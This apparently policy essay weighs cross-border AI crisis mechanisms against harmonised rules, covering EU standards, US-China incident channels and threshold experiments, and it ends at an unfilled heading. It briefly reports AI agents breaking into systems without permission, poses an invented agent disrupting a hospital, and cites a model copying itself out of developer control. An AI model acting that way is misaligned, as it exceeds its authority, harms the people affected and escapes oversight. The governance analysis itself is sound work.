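# Crisis Mechanisms or Harmonised Rules: What International AI Cooperation Should Build First

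## What the two approaches are and why the choice arose

Governments that cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) can align their laws, technical standards and safety tests, so that developers face much the same requirements in every country. They can also prepare for an AI system causing harm across borders, by agreeing who watches for trouble, who warns whom, and who has the authority to switch something off. Governments can do both, but few officials know the subject well, and rival governments seldom meet and don't trust each other much, so whichever they take up first can easily crowd out the other. Which to do first became a practical question in 2026.

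### The terms

Harmonised rules are laws, standards or tests that countries have made the same, or that they accept from one another. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose title includes the phrase "harmonised rules on artificial intelligence", sets one law where there might have been 27. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants has one set of duties to prepare for, whether it sells in Lisbon or Warsaw. Countries can also keep their own tests and accept each other's certificates, so that they don't have to agree on a common text.

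EU law uses the term "harmonised standard" in a much narrower sense. The European Commission asks one of the European standards bodies to write a technical standard in support of a particular law. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers, though they can still show that it does not. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but proving compliance another way will often be more trouble. A test that Japan and the UK both use is harmonised in the everyday sense, but using it does not give a company this presumption under EU law.

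An operational crisis mechanism is a standing arrangement that sets out who detects, warns, decides and acts when an AI incident crosses borders. The current example is the "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to establish. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes their near-identical statements. The channel is only a partial example because it covers the warning, and someone must still detect the incident, decide what to do and act.

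A fire-break is a measure prepared in advance to stop an incident spreading, such as suspending a model, cutting its access or halting computation. Stock exchanges have used something similar for decades. When the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt trading automatically for fifteen minutes. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call for "circuit breakers" for AI, along with protocols for shutting models down. A simple fire-break could be for a cloud company to set up and practise a way to revoke all of an AI agent's passwords in one step.

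"Fire-break" is only a description here, borrowed from forestry, where crews clear a strip of ground so that a fire runs out of fuel. Nuclear strategists have long used the word for the line between conventional and nuclear war. Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalled its use in the dispute over the neutron bomb, a small weapon that would kill by radiation and do less damage to buildings. Opponents feared that commanders would want to use so modest a bomb where other nuclear weapons were out of the question, which would "blur the firebreak". Watts (2013), in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, calls a firebreak wide when a country's leaders are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The strategists' firebreak therefore exists in the minds of decision-makers, and every crossing may weaken it. The AI version consists of a switch, a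 procedure and a person with the authority to use them, and people can rehearse it as often as they like.

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024. States that ratify it are legally bound to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A political commitment is a promise between governments that lacks this legal force.

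### What an arrangement does, and what form it takes

"Treaty" describes a legal form, whereas "harmonised rules", "crisis mechanisms" and "fire-breaks" describe what an arrangement does. People often confuse form with function, and so object to a proposed hotline on the grounds that nobody will sign an AI treaty. That may be true, but it has little to do with the hotline. Treating form and function as separate questions gives four combinations, all of which have real examples.

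| | Legally binding | Not legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| Aligns conduct beforehand | EU AI Act; Council of Europe convention | EU harmonised standards; the US-China understanding on military AI |
| Organises the response | US-Soviet nuclear accidents agreement of 1971; International Health Regulations | US-China incident channel; contacts between experts during a cyberattack |

The Cold War produced crisis mechanisms with full legal backing. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes two of them, the 1963 Hotline Agreement and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, as possible models for AI. The 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and cause a war, but it did not remove any warheads. Public health has a similar arrangement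 with far more members, the International Health Regulations, which Mengesha (2026) cites in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The regulations require states to report a warning signal within a fixed time, even while they are still unsure what it means.

Rules of conduct do not need legal force. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more broadly that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control". A treaty clause on the same matter would be hard to draft and harder to verify. The political commitment took one meeting, though the two accounts already differ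 on how specific it is.

Some crisis arrangements have little formal structure. When the WannaCry ransomware locked computers around the world in 2017, technical experts in different countries could deal with each other directly. Chatham House concludes from that episode that such channels can work outside the constraints of normal diplomacy.

Schelling thought that tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones, because they exist in stubborn minds and not "on destructible paper". Mengesha makes a milder suggestion about AI, that transparency about how each party would respond may do much to improve coordination without any legal commitment, but he has not tested it. The convention in Schelling's own example took decades to become established, and it concerned a weapon whose effects everybody had seen. AI incidents have no such history, so his example shows that informal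 arrangements can hold but is little evidence of whether those for AI will.

One instrument can serve both purposes. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* outlines a treaty organisation that would set basic safety requirements and run a crisis response mechanism. The US-China dialogue also combines the two. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

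Some measures, such as incident reporting and shared vocabulary, belong to both approaches. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, points out that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but warns that "reporting is not response". Governments can harmonise reporting laws like any other rules, and these laws also supply the facts that a crisis mechanism needs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need such a requirement at home before they could agree on when to warn each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard way of classifying nuclear incidents, which Mengesha values because it lets officials understand each other quickly in an emergency without arguing over definitions. Since a crisis response depends on a few rules like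 these, the choice is whether governments should agree on those first or go for the much larger body of rules on how companies build, test and sell AI.

### Why 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, often online. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health data portal, VOA reported. Agents also tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government websites that year, according to Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026). Meanwhile, progress towards broad agreement on rules had stalled. Wilkinson and colleagues judged binding, enforceable coordination "close to impossible" on many aspects of AI governance. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think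 tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Crisis mechanisms looked attractive because the trouble had already arrived and there were still no common rules. But this does not settle the matter, since the distrust that delays common rules could equally delay a warning system, which also requires governments to share embarrassing information with each other.

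### Who is involved

Whether anything gets built depends first on the United States and China. The US hosts many of the largest developers, and Wilkinson and colleagues think it has no incentive to constrain them through international agreements when it can regulate them at home. They argue that China cannot accept inspections that would expose its companies' model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outsiders. Neither objection rules out a warning channel, and both leaders have left some room for agreement. Trump told CBS News "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they do not put the US in second place. Xi has asked for more laws and for "early warning and emergency response systems", which amounts to asking for both approaches. Both remarks appear in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026).

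The EU has put more into harmonised rules than anyone else, but Wilkinson and colleagues think it is drifting from safety towards "competitiveness" under pressure from industry and fear of an American backlash. The middle powers, countries such as the United Kingdom that have influence but do not lead in AI, worry about losing access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Wilkinson and colleagues think this worry has made them less keen on strict rules. Avoiding such rules does not protect them from other people's AI agents, as Australia found out. Many poorer countries depend on American or Chinese technology and have even less say.

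The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN includes states that smaller groups leave out, but it generally cannot overrule a government that disagrees.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, though some now use "security" or another word instead of "safety" in their names. Wilkinson and colleagues would give them formal duties in a crisis, and funding for those duties, in addition to advising and monitoring risk. Triolo suggested that the technical staff for a US-China channel might work from such institutes.

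Developers hold most of the relevant data on what their models can do and how they fail. Several have published safety policies that set out when they will hold back a model. Mengesha criticises these policies as inward-looking. Each company has worked out its own triggers, and in an emergency it would be discussing a joint response with governments and other companies for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason.

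### An invented case: the hospital

The following case is fictional. At hour 0 an AI agent run by a company in State A enters the network of a hospital in State B. At hour 6 the hospital can no longer rely on its systems, and ambulances are diverted to other hospitals. At hour 10 the company notices what its agent has been doing. Systems in State C are also affected.

The story is plausible. Chan told VOA that a US-China channel would be for incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The company might even take longer than ten hours. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and then connected it to the incident.

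Most of the remaining terms can be explained with this timeline. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. One has clearly occurred by hour 6. Whether one has occurred at hour 0 depends on the definition, because some definitions require that harm has already happened, while others don't. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't because someone intervened. This would have been a near miss if the hospital's technicians had removed the agent at hour 1, before it damaged anything.

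An alert threshold is the stated condition that obliges or entitles someone to warn another government. Unauthorised entry by an agent would meet one kind of threshold at hour 0, when nobody knows the entry has happened. Serious physical harm would meet another at hour 6, when the hospital knows its computers have failed but probably doesn't know why. The warning is a notification, and the case needs at least two, one from the company to State A and one from State A to States B and C.

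Attribution means establishing which system, operator or state caused the incident, and whether it was intentional. State B has good reason to suspect an attack, but it could also mistakenly blame AI for an ordinary technical fault. When outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reported that the investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

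Harmonised rules would have helped mainly before hour 0. If States A and B had required the same test of the agent, and the test was a good one, the agent might never have reached the hospital. A crisis mechanism would not keep the agent out, but it could shorten the four hours between the first diverted ambulance and the moment the company notices. It could also alert State C, which at hour 10 may still think it has a local computer fault.

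## The case for putting each approach first

Either approach can come first without excluding the other. Mengesha argues that AI policy neglects response, but still thinks prevention is the best investment against existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably final outcome. He asks where additional effort would do the most good, given how many people already work on prevention. In diplomacy, the question is how to use the next negotiating round and the next dozen officials.

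### The case for crisis mechanisms

Prevention will sometimes fail, and with enough AI systems in use, some failure becomes likely even if each system looks very safe on its own. To use invented numbers, if 100 systems each have a 99 per cent chance of getting through the year without a serious failure, and failures are independent, the chance that all 100 get through is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63 per cent.

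Real systems are not independent, because many products run on the same few models. If the 100 systems only ever failed together, the chance of any failure would drop to 1 per cent, but all 100 would fail at once. The illustration also makes a strong case for prevention, because if better testing raises each system to 99.9 per cent, the chance of at least one failure falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to have some capacity to respond, but it does little to settle whether to build that capacity first.

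Both sides can cite the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 as evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, including parts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The attack cost the NHS £92 million. An advocate of rules would point out that prevention was available and would have cost far less. An advocate of crisis mechanisms would reply that prevention failed anyway, and that some hospital trusts then shut down their own systems because they did not get central advice early enough.

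Rivals can agree to warn each other without agreeing on much else. To harmonise a safety test, two governments have to settle what counts as dangerous, how likely the danger is and who may inspect the results. Mengesha observes that governments and companies that disagree on these points can still tell each other what they would do if harm occurred or seemed close. His principle is "interoperability over uniformity", which means that each government keeps its own procedures and makes sure they work with the other's. This requires less agreement than harmonisation, so it is more likely to last if relations worsen.

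The case for starting with a less demanding approach is stronger when the more demanding one is harder to achieve. Wilkinson and colleagues think the more demanding one is very far out of reach, for reasons that better drafting won't remove. Besides the American and Chinese objections to constraints and inspections, they point out that governments cannot check what companies tell them. The UK's AI institute started with £100 million for two years, which by their comparison is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts, and it is hard to enforce a rule when the parties can't agree on whether someone has broken it. At the UN, the need for consensus tends to weaken agreed texts. They conclude that rapid progress may only become possible once the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore.

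Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, adds that Washington, besides being able to regulate at home, had no standard of its own to export and chose to denounce foreign regulation instead of negotiating over it. It might want factories, bases or intelligence from other countries, but it wanted very little from them on AI. Leicht also doubts that a negotiated text would stay relevant long enough to be signed. The EU's AI Act began as technical product regulation, but when AI became politically important, heads of government reopened compromises their officials had already made, and the Act nearly failed.

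But it did pass, which weakens that example. Leicht's essay seems to date from 2025, and American policy has changed since then. The incident channel with Beijing followed a summer of incidents and is close to the "narrow, transactional, and reactive" cooperation he predicted. But the two countries' dialogue also covers testing models before release, the preventive kind of cooperation that he had nearly dismissed.

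Leicht, like Wilkinson and colleagues, argues less for hotlines than for drafting in advance the agreements governments might sign after a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues' model is an American-led amendment on refrigerant gases, whose text was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016. Leicht wants short, modular proposals that leaders could use in a crisis meeting at 2am. He worries about what they would sign otherwise, and cites as a warning the Treaty of Versailles, where anger at Germany overrode expert advice. Both therefore value crisis preparation partly as a route to better rules, so they only partly support the case for building a crisis mechanism for its own sake.

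One objection to putting crisis mechanisms first is that distrust blocks them too. When COVID-19 appeared, the world already had the International Health Regulations and an emergency committee. Governments still improvised, competed for vaccines and blamed each other for the outbreak. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to a disputed origin, politicised expertise and a World Health Organization with no enforcement power. They contrast it with the 2008 financial crisis, when every major economy was in trouble at once, officials understood the cause, and central banks already had the authority to act. The best reply to the objection is therefore that governments should start with technical incidents that threaten everyone in much the same way, such as a runaway AI agent attacking computer networks, and expect less from a mechanism when the parties dispute who is to blame.

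Advocates also argue that governments can build crisis mechanisms sooner. Mengesha thinks it is better to start with an imperfect arrangement than to wait for a perfect one, particularly where people have to learn by doing. He cites the health regulations, under which countries still have less capacity than they formally promised, because capacity takes years to build. His proposal, a registry of response plans, needs little more than some scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, a reviewer and regular exercises.

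But an arrangement that is easy to set up may not be much use. Mengesha admits that organisations might file detailed plans that they can't carry out and don't intend to. The United States and China agreed on a channel far faster than the EU agreed on the AI Act, but they agreed only to establish it. Staffing it around the clock with competent people, and authorising them to share useful information, could take much longer.

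### Why too few people pay for response

Mengesha argues that companies and governments have not already built response capacity, despite its usefulness, because it is a public good, meaning that people can benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay for it. The benefits are spread over many people, while the burden falls on the few who must slow development, narrow a product's use or pay for staff who spend most of the year waiting. In the hospital case, suppose that the company in State A had paid for a night team that could spot a stray agent within an hour. Patients in State B would have gained most, and State C would have gained too, without either country paying anything, while the company would have gained little for its money.

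Each party therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. A company also has reasons not to say in advance exactly when it would act. Vague plans leave it room to bargain with regulators and competitors, while a published trigger can embarrass it by going off too often or failing to go off. Mengesha expects that even if someone builds a warning system, without steady funding it will decay into an occasional check that warns nobody in time.

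This explains well why companies will not build enough response capacity unless governments push or pay them. It is a weaker argument for putting response first, because prevention has the same problem. A safer model also protects people who paid nothing for it, and Mengesha himself thinks societies probably spend too little on safety in general. His case for response therefore also depends on it being more neglected than prevention. He supports this claim with a survey of existing work, which found plenty on testing, audits and restrictions on use but very little on coordination in a crisis. Counting policies and proposals doesn't show how much good additional spending would do. Still, the first few hours of planning usually achieve more than later ones, and most governments have barely begun to plan a joint response to an AI incident.

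### What the threshold experiments found

Mengesha also draws on experiments about cooperation to avoid a catastrophe. In a threshold public-goods game, players can pay into a common pot, and everyone suffers a loss unless the pot reaches a certain level. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play such a game in groups of ten. They wanted to know what happens when nobody is sure what that level is.

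Each student could give up to 20 poker chips, of which the first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player in the group 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every player lost €15. With a threshold of 150 chips, if every player gave 15, each earned €12.50 from the game. If nobody gave anything, each player finished the game €4 down, which came out of a separate €20 they had received for taking part. Before giving, every player proposed a target for the group and announced a personal pledge, which everyone could see but which was not binding.

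Some groups knew the threshold exactly. Others knew only a range in which every value was equally likely, and a computer picked the threshold at the end. The average threshold was always 150.

| Threshold (chips) | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
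| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group was certain to suffer it. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that behaviour would change between these two ranges. An expensive chip costs its giver 95 cents, after the 5 cents that come back. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip within it lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the reduction is only 5 percentage points, worth 75 cents. That is less than the chip costs, so a selfish player will stop giving even if everybody else is doing their share. The break-even width is 15 divided by 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

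Mengesha reports the result a little too broadly, writing that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by the same two economists, found that cooperation collapsed when players did not know the location, but not when they did not know how bad the loss would be. If this carries over to AI, governments can still cooperate if they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, but disagreement about how close it is will damage cooperation much more.

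The pledges are a more serious problem for him. He thinks uncertainty does harm by making each party doubt what the others will do, so he recommends that they disclose their plans to each other. The students did disclose their plans, but under the widest range 82 per cent broke their pledges. Doubt about the others may have contributed, but with such a wide range it didn't pay to give even if everyone else kept their word. Announcements work better when the threshold is known. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe an experiment by other researchers in which pledges greatly improved a group's chance of reaching a known threshold, because rich players could signal that they would make up for poor ones.

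Their own experiment tested whether a warning can rescue cooperation once it is under way. They had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90 per cent of groups reached it, but only 30 per cent gave that much when players knew just that it lay somewhere between $0 and $240. Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. With a range of $84 to $156, 40 per cent reached $120, hardly better than with no warning. With a range of $108 to $132, 70 per cent did. There were only ten groups in each condition, so even the improvement to 70 per cent could be chance.

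A larger experiment only partly fits this pattern. Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online for *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. When the target required about half of the players' money, uncertainty did not reduce what they gave, possibly because the range was narrower than in earlier studies. When it required three-quarters of their money, 64 per cent of groups that knew the exact target reached it, while only 28 per cent of groups that didn't know it gave that much. So uncertainty did the most harm when cooperation was expensive, but more than a third of groups fell short of the higher target even when they knew exactly what it was.

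These laboratory games are good at showing whether people respond to an incentive as a theory predicts, with everything else held constant, but they can't show how large the effect would be among states. Students playing for €15 have no voters, no companies lobbying them and no history with each other. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the chips as a metaphor for what countries need to do about the climate, and Hurlstone and colleagues warn that matching the amounts in such a game to real ones is extremely difficult. The players also knew the range and the odds, which nobody knows for AI. In other experiments players didn't know the odds either, and *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some of these found worse outcomes while others found no significant difference.

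AI also differs from the game in how contributions add up. One student's chips can replace another's, just as one country's emission cuts can replace another's. But if nine developers are careful and the tenth releases an agent that breaks into hospitals, the other nine's care doesn't undo the damage.

With these limits in mind, the experiments give some support to each side. They suggest that governments will hold back from expensive restraint while nobody knows where the danger lies, which is a reason to prepare for failure. But Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need enforcement, citing the trade restrictions that protect the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol, and this supports binding rules. They also warn that early warnings of a tipping point may be wrong or come too late to act on. An alert threshold for AI incidents at least avoids the uncertainty about where the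 threshold lies, because governments choose it themselves and can make it as exact as they like. However, crossing it carries no automatic penalty like the €15 loss in the experiments or the damage from a climate tipping point, so a government that crosses it and keeps quiet may suffer no consequences.

### The case for rules

The best argument for starting with rules is that no response can undo some kinds of harm. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen and releases it, a quick response will not save the first victims. If thieves copy a model's weights and pass them around, nobody can recover every copy. Mengesha concedes the point for the worst cases, where he thinks prevention still matters most.

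Advocates of crisis mechanisms reply that even in irreversible disasters, some of the damage usually comes later. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the death rate fell sharply once vaccines arrived. A faster response can help later victims even when it comes too late for the first. This reply fails for a catastrophe with no later stage, such as extinction, and is weak for one that unfolds faster than people can act. In those cases, advocates can only argue from feasibility, since a rule that governments never adopt prevents nothing, however important its purpose.

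A second argument is that alerts need shared definitions. If two governments define "serious incident" differently, one will ignore calls the other makes on their hotline, or hear nothing when it expected a call. Mengesha acknowledges that definitions are harder to agree on for AI than for nuclear power or disease, because AI incidents have no clear boundaries. His example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control and then fails to improve itself further. It is hard to say whether that is an emergency, a near miss or a curiosity.

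Supporters of crisis mechanisms can reply that definitions are only a small part of harmonisation. Two governments can warn each other about AI agents loose in hospital networks without agreeing on how to test recruitment software. They don't need identical lists of incidents either. Each could promise to call when an incident on its own list occurs, provided it has shown the other that list. The definitions will be poor at first, but practice would probably improve them faster than another year of drafting.

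Critics can also object that a hotline gives governments an excuse to avoid restraint. Leaders who have signed something called an AI safety agreement can tell voters they have dealt with the problem. This resembles moral hazard in insurance, where people take less care because someone else will cover the loss. Mengesha raises a similar concern about false confidence, in which organisations treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation.

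The best reply is that governments avoided restraint for years without a hotline as an excuse. Wilkinson and colleagues list commercial pressure, rivalry and lack of expertise among the causes, and all of these would exist even if nobody had proposed a hotline. A working crisis mechanism also creates a record of incidents, which could make restraint harder to refuse. I find this reply only partly convincing, because the danger of a mechanism displacing stricter rules is greatest just after an incident, when the public wants action and the opportunity for such rules is brief. A new channel would be the easiest thing for leaders to announce at that moment.

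Finally, rules cover slow harms that never become an emergency. Recruitment software may reject qualified applicants from one ethnic group for years. Heavy use of chatbots may gradually damage the mental health of vulnerable people, and whole industries may come to depend on two or three AI providers. None of these harms would set off an alert on any single day. A government that built only crisis mechanisms could be well prepared for the hospital attack but have no way to help the rejected applicants.

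That is a strong reason to have rules, but a weaker reason to put international ones first. A country can ban discriminatory recruitment software on its own, but it needs a foreign partner to receive a foreign warning. International agreement also has a poor record on slow harms. Wilkinson and colleagues point to climate change, where decades of negotiation have produced inadequate commitments. National law has limits too, since a large foreign company may leave a small country's market rather than change its product. Hardly any country can solve the problem of dependence on a few providers by itself.

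### What the order depends on

A simple formula helps to sort these arguments. Let p be the chance of a serious incident in a given year and L the loss if it happens. Prevention cuts the chance by a fraction a, and response cuts the damage by a fraction b. The expected loss, which is the average over many such years, is then

p(1 − a) × L(1 − b).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p = 10 per cent, L = $100 billion, a = 20 per cent and b = 30 per cent. With neither measure, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. With both, the chance falls to 8 per cent and the damage to $70 billion, so the expected loss is $5.6 billion. The table shows what happens if governments achieve only one of the two, and how the results change with a and b.

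| | Prevention only | Response only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 20%, b = 30% | $8.0bn | $7.0bn | $5.6bn |
| a = 30%, b = 20% | $7.0bn | $8.0bn | $5.6bn |
| a = 20%, b = 0 (irreversible harm) | $8.0bn | $10.0bn | $8.0bn |

Response is the better choice in the first row and prevention is in the second, only because a different fraction is larger. The values of p and L don't affect the ranking, so two governments could disagree completely about how likely and how terrible an AI disaster is and still agree on what to do first. They would need to agree on a and b, which nobody has measured. Staffing matters too, since a measure that needs few people may be the better use of the next dozen officials even if its effect is smaller.

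For irreversible harm, b is close to zero, so response does almost nothing to reduce the damage. Most real risks combine reversible and irreversible harm. If response cuts only the reversible damage, by 30 per cent, and two-thirds of the damage is reversible, it reduces expected damage as much as a 20 per cent cut in probability. If more than a third of the damage is irreversible, that cut in probability reduces expected damage more. Much of the disagreement about priorities may therefore be about which disasters people have in mind. People who picture hospital computers failing for a day will tend to favour response, while those thinking of an engineered pandemic will tend to favour prevention.

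The formula also suggests that the worry about a hotline becoming an excuse applies mainly to weak mechanisms. Suppose governments already have the 20 per cent cut from prevention, leaving an 8 per cent yearly chance of an incident and an expected loss of $8 billion. They then add a crisis mechanism with b = 30 per cent and grow careless. The mechanism does net harm only if the yearly chance rises above about 11.4 per cent, which is higher than before any prevention and would be a large increase for one hotline to cause. But if the mechanism is mostly for show and b is only 5 per cent, a rise to about 8.4 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit.

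A less effective measure can save more at first if it takes effect sooner. Suppose that rules would cut the expected loss by $4 billion a year but take six years to put in place, while a crisis mechanism would cut it by $2 billion a year and take one. Counted separately, the mechanism would have saved $18 billion after ten years and the rules $16 billion. After twenty years, the rules would have saved $56 billion and the mechanism $38 billion.

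## How rules are harmonised across borders, and how far this has gone

The six-year delay in the last example was invented, but it is close to the real average for a harmonised standard in the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, in which the two main European standards bodies defend their record, gives an average of 6.1 years in 2024. That period runs from the Commission's work on its request for a standard to the standard's citation in the Official Journal. Some other ways of aligning rules are much quicker, but they put less pressure on companies.

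### Four methods

Countries can adopt a common legal text. The EU can do this because its legislature can pass regulations that apply directly in every member state, but the process is slow even there. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024, and the last of its rules will apply in August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Countries without a shared legislature need a treaty, such as the Council of Europe convention, to get a similar result.

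Technical standards supply the details that a law leaves open. A law might require an AI system to be accurate, and a standard specifies how to measure accuracy and what to record. Specialists from companies, universities and public bodies negotiate the text, so developing a standard mainly takes several years of their time.

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests or inspections. Each country has to trust the other's inspectors, and building that trust can take longer than writing a law. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they began doing so only in 2017, after years of assessing each other's inspectorates. The arrangement did not cover every EU country until 2019.

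The easiest method is a mapping table, or crosswalk, which lists each requirement in one framework beside its nearest equivalent in another. The US standards agency NIST published its AI risk management framework in January 2023, and by October it had worked with Singapore to map it to that country's AI Verify testing framework. A company that has applied one framework can see what work it can reuse for the other. But the table doesn't oblige anyone to accept anything, and it doesn't resolve any substantive disagreements between the frameworks.

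| Method | Example | Time taken | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common legal text | EU AI Act | 7 years from proposal to full effect | Political bargaining |
| Technical standard | EU harmonised standards | 6.1 years on average | Specialists' time |
| Mutual recognition | EU-US medicine inspections | 21 years to cover the whole EU | Checking the other side's inspectors |
| Mapping table | NIST and Singapore | 9 months | A few officials' time |

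The times are not strictly comparable, because the first two are for writing rules and the other two are for connecting existing rules. Still, they help explain why people who want quick progress at the UN tend to start from existing texts. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI led the discussions on safe AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue in July 2026. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which they wrote together, calls for a common baseline drawn from principles and standards that governments have already endorsed. They also want a few countries to try cross-border "sandboxes", in which regulators jointly supervise tests of new products, as financial regulators already do.

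### How one standard went through the EU process

EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to complete the standardisation process. It covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring and police work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life.

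The process starts with a request from the Commission. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, it asked CEN and CENELEC to produce AI standards by April 2025. When it became clear that the standards would not be ready in time, it issued a new request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which the standards bodies also missed.

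A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the committee's size, the need for consensus among very different members, and the novelty of the subject. Standards usually record what good engineers already do, but for parts of the AI Act there was no settled practice, so the committee had to invent one and agree on it at the same time.

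National standards bodies then comment on the draft and vote on it in a public enquiry. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the enquiry dates as 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. A second, formal vote normally follows. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed AI standards could skip this vote if the enquiry went well, with the drafters dealing with any comments in the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote saves time, but a mistake spotted during the enquiry could stay in the published standard until the next edition.

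CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was more than fourteen months after the first deadline. After a standard is adopted, the European Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law and cites it if it does, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026.

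The Irish law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that companies following the standard now have the presumption of conformity, but only for Article 17 of the Act, which deals with quality management. They still have to show in some other way that their data are sound and their systems accurate and secure.

EN 18286 was late, but it took less time than the average standard written in Europe. It was cited about three years and five months after the first request. By CEN-CENELEC's figures, the average is 4.3 years, with 3.1 for drafting and 1.2 for publication and citation. The Commission had allowed less than two years for drafting in a field with few established methods, so the deadline was probably never realistic.

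The same figures show a conflict between harmonising inside the EU and harmonising with the rest of the world. Harmonised standards based on international ones took 4.4 years to draft, compared with 3.1 for those written from scratch in Europe. When no EU law was involved, the times were almost the same, at 2.7 and 2.6 years. CEN-CENELEC blame the extra checks that come with harmonisation, though they have an interest in faulting the Commission's part of the process. It may also be hard to make an international text fit a European law it wasn't written for.

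### What is still missing, and the 2026 Omnibus

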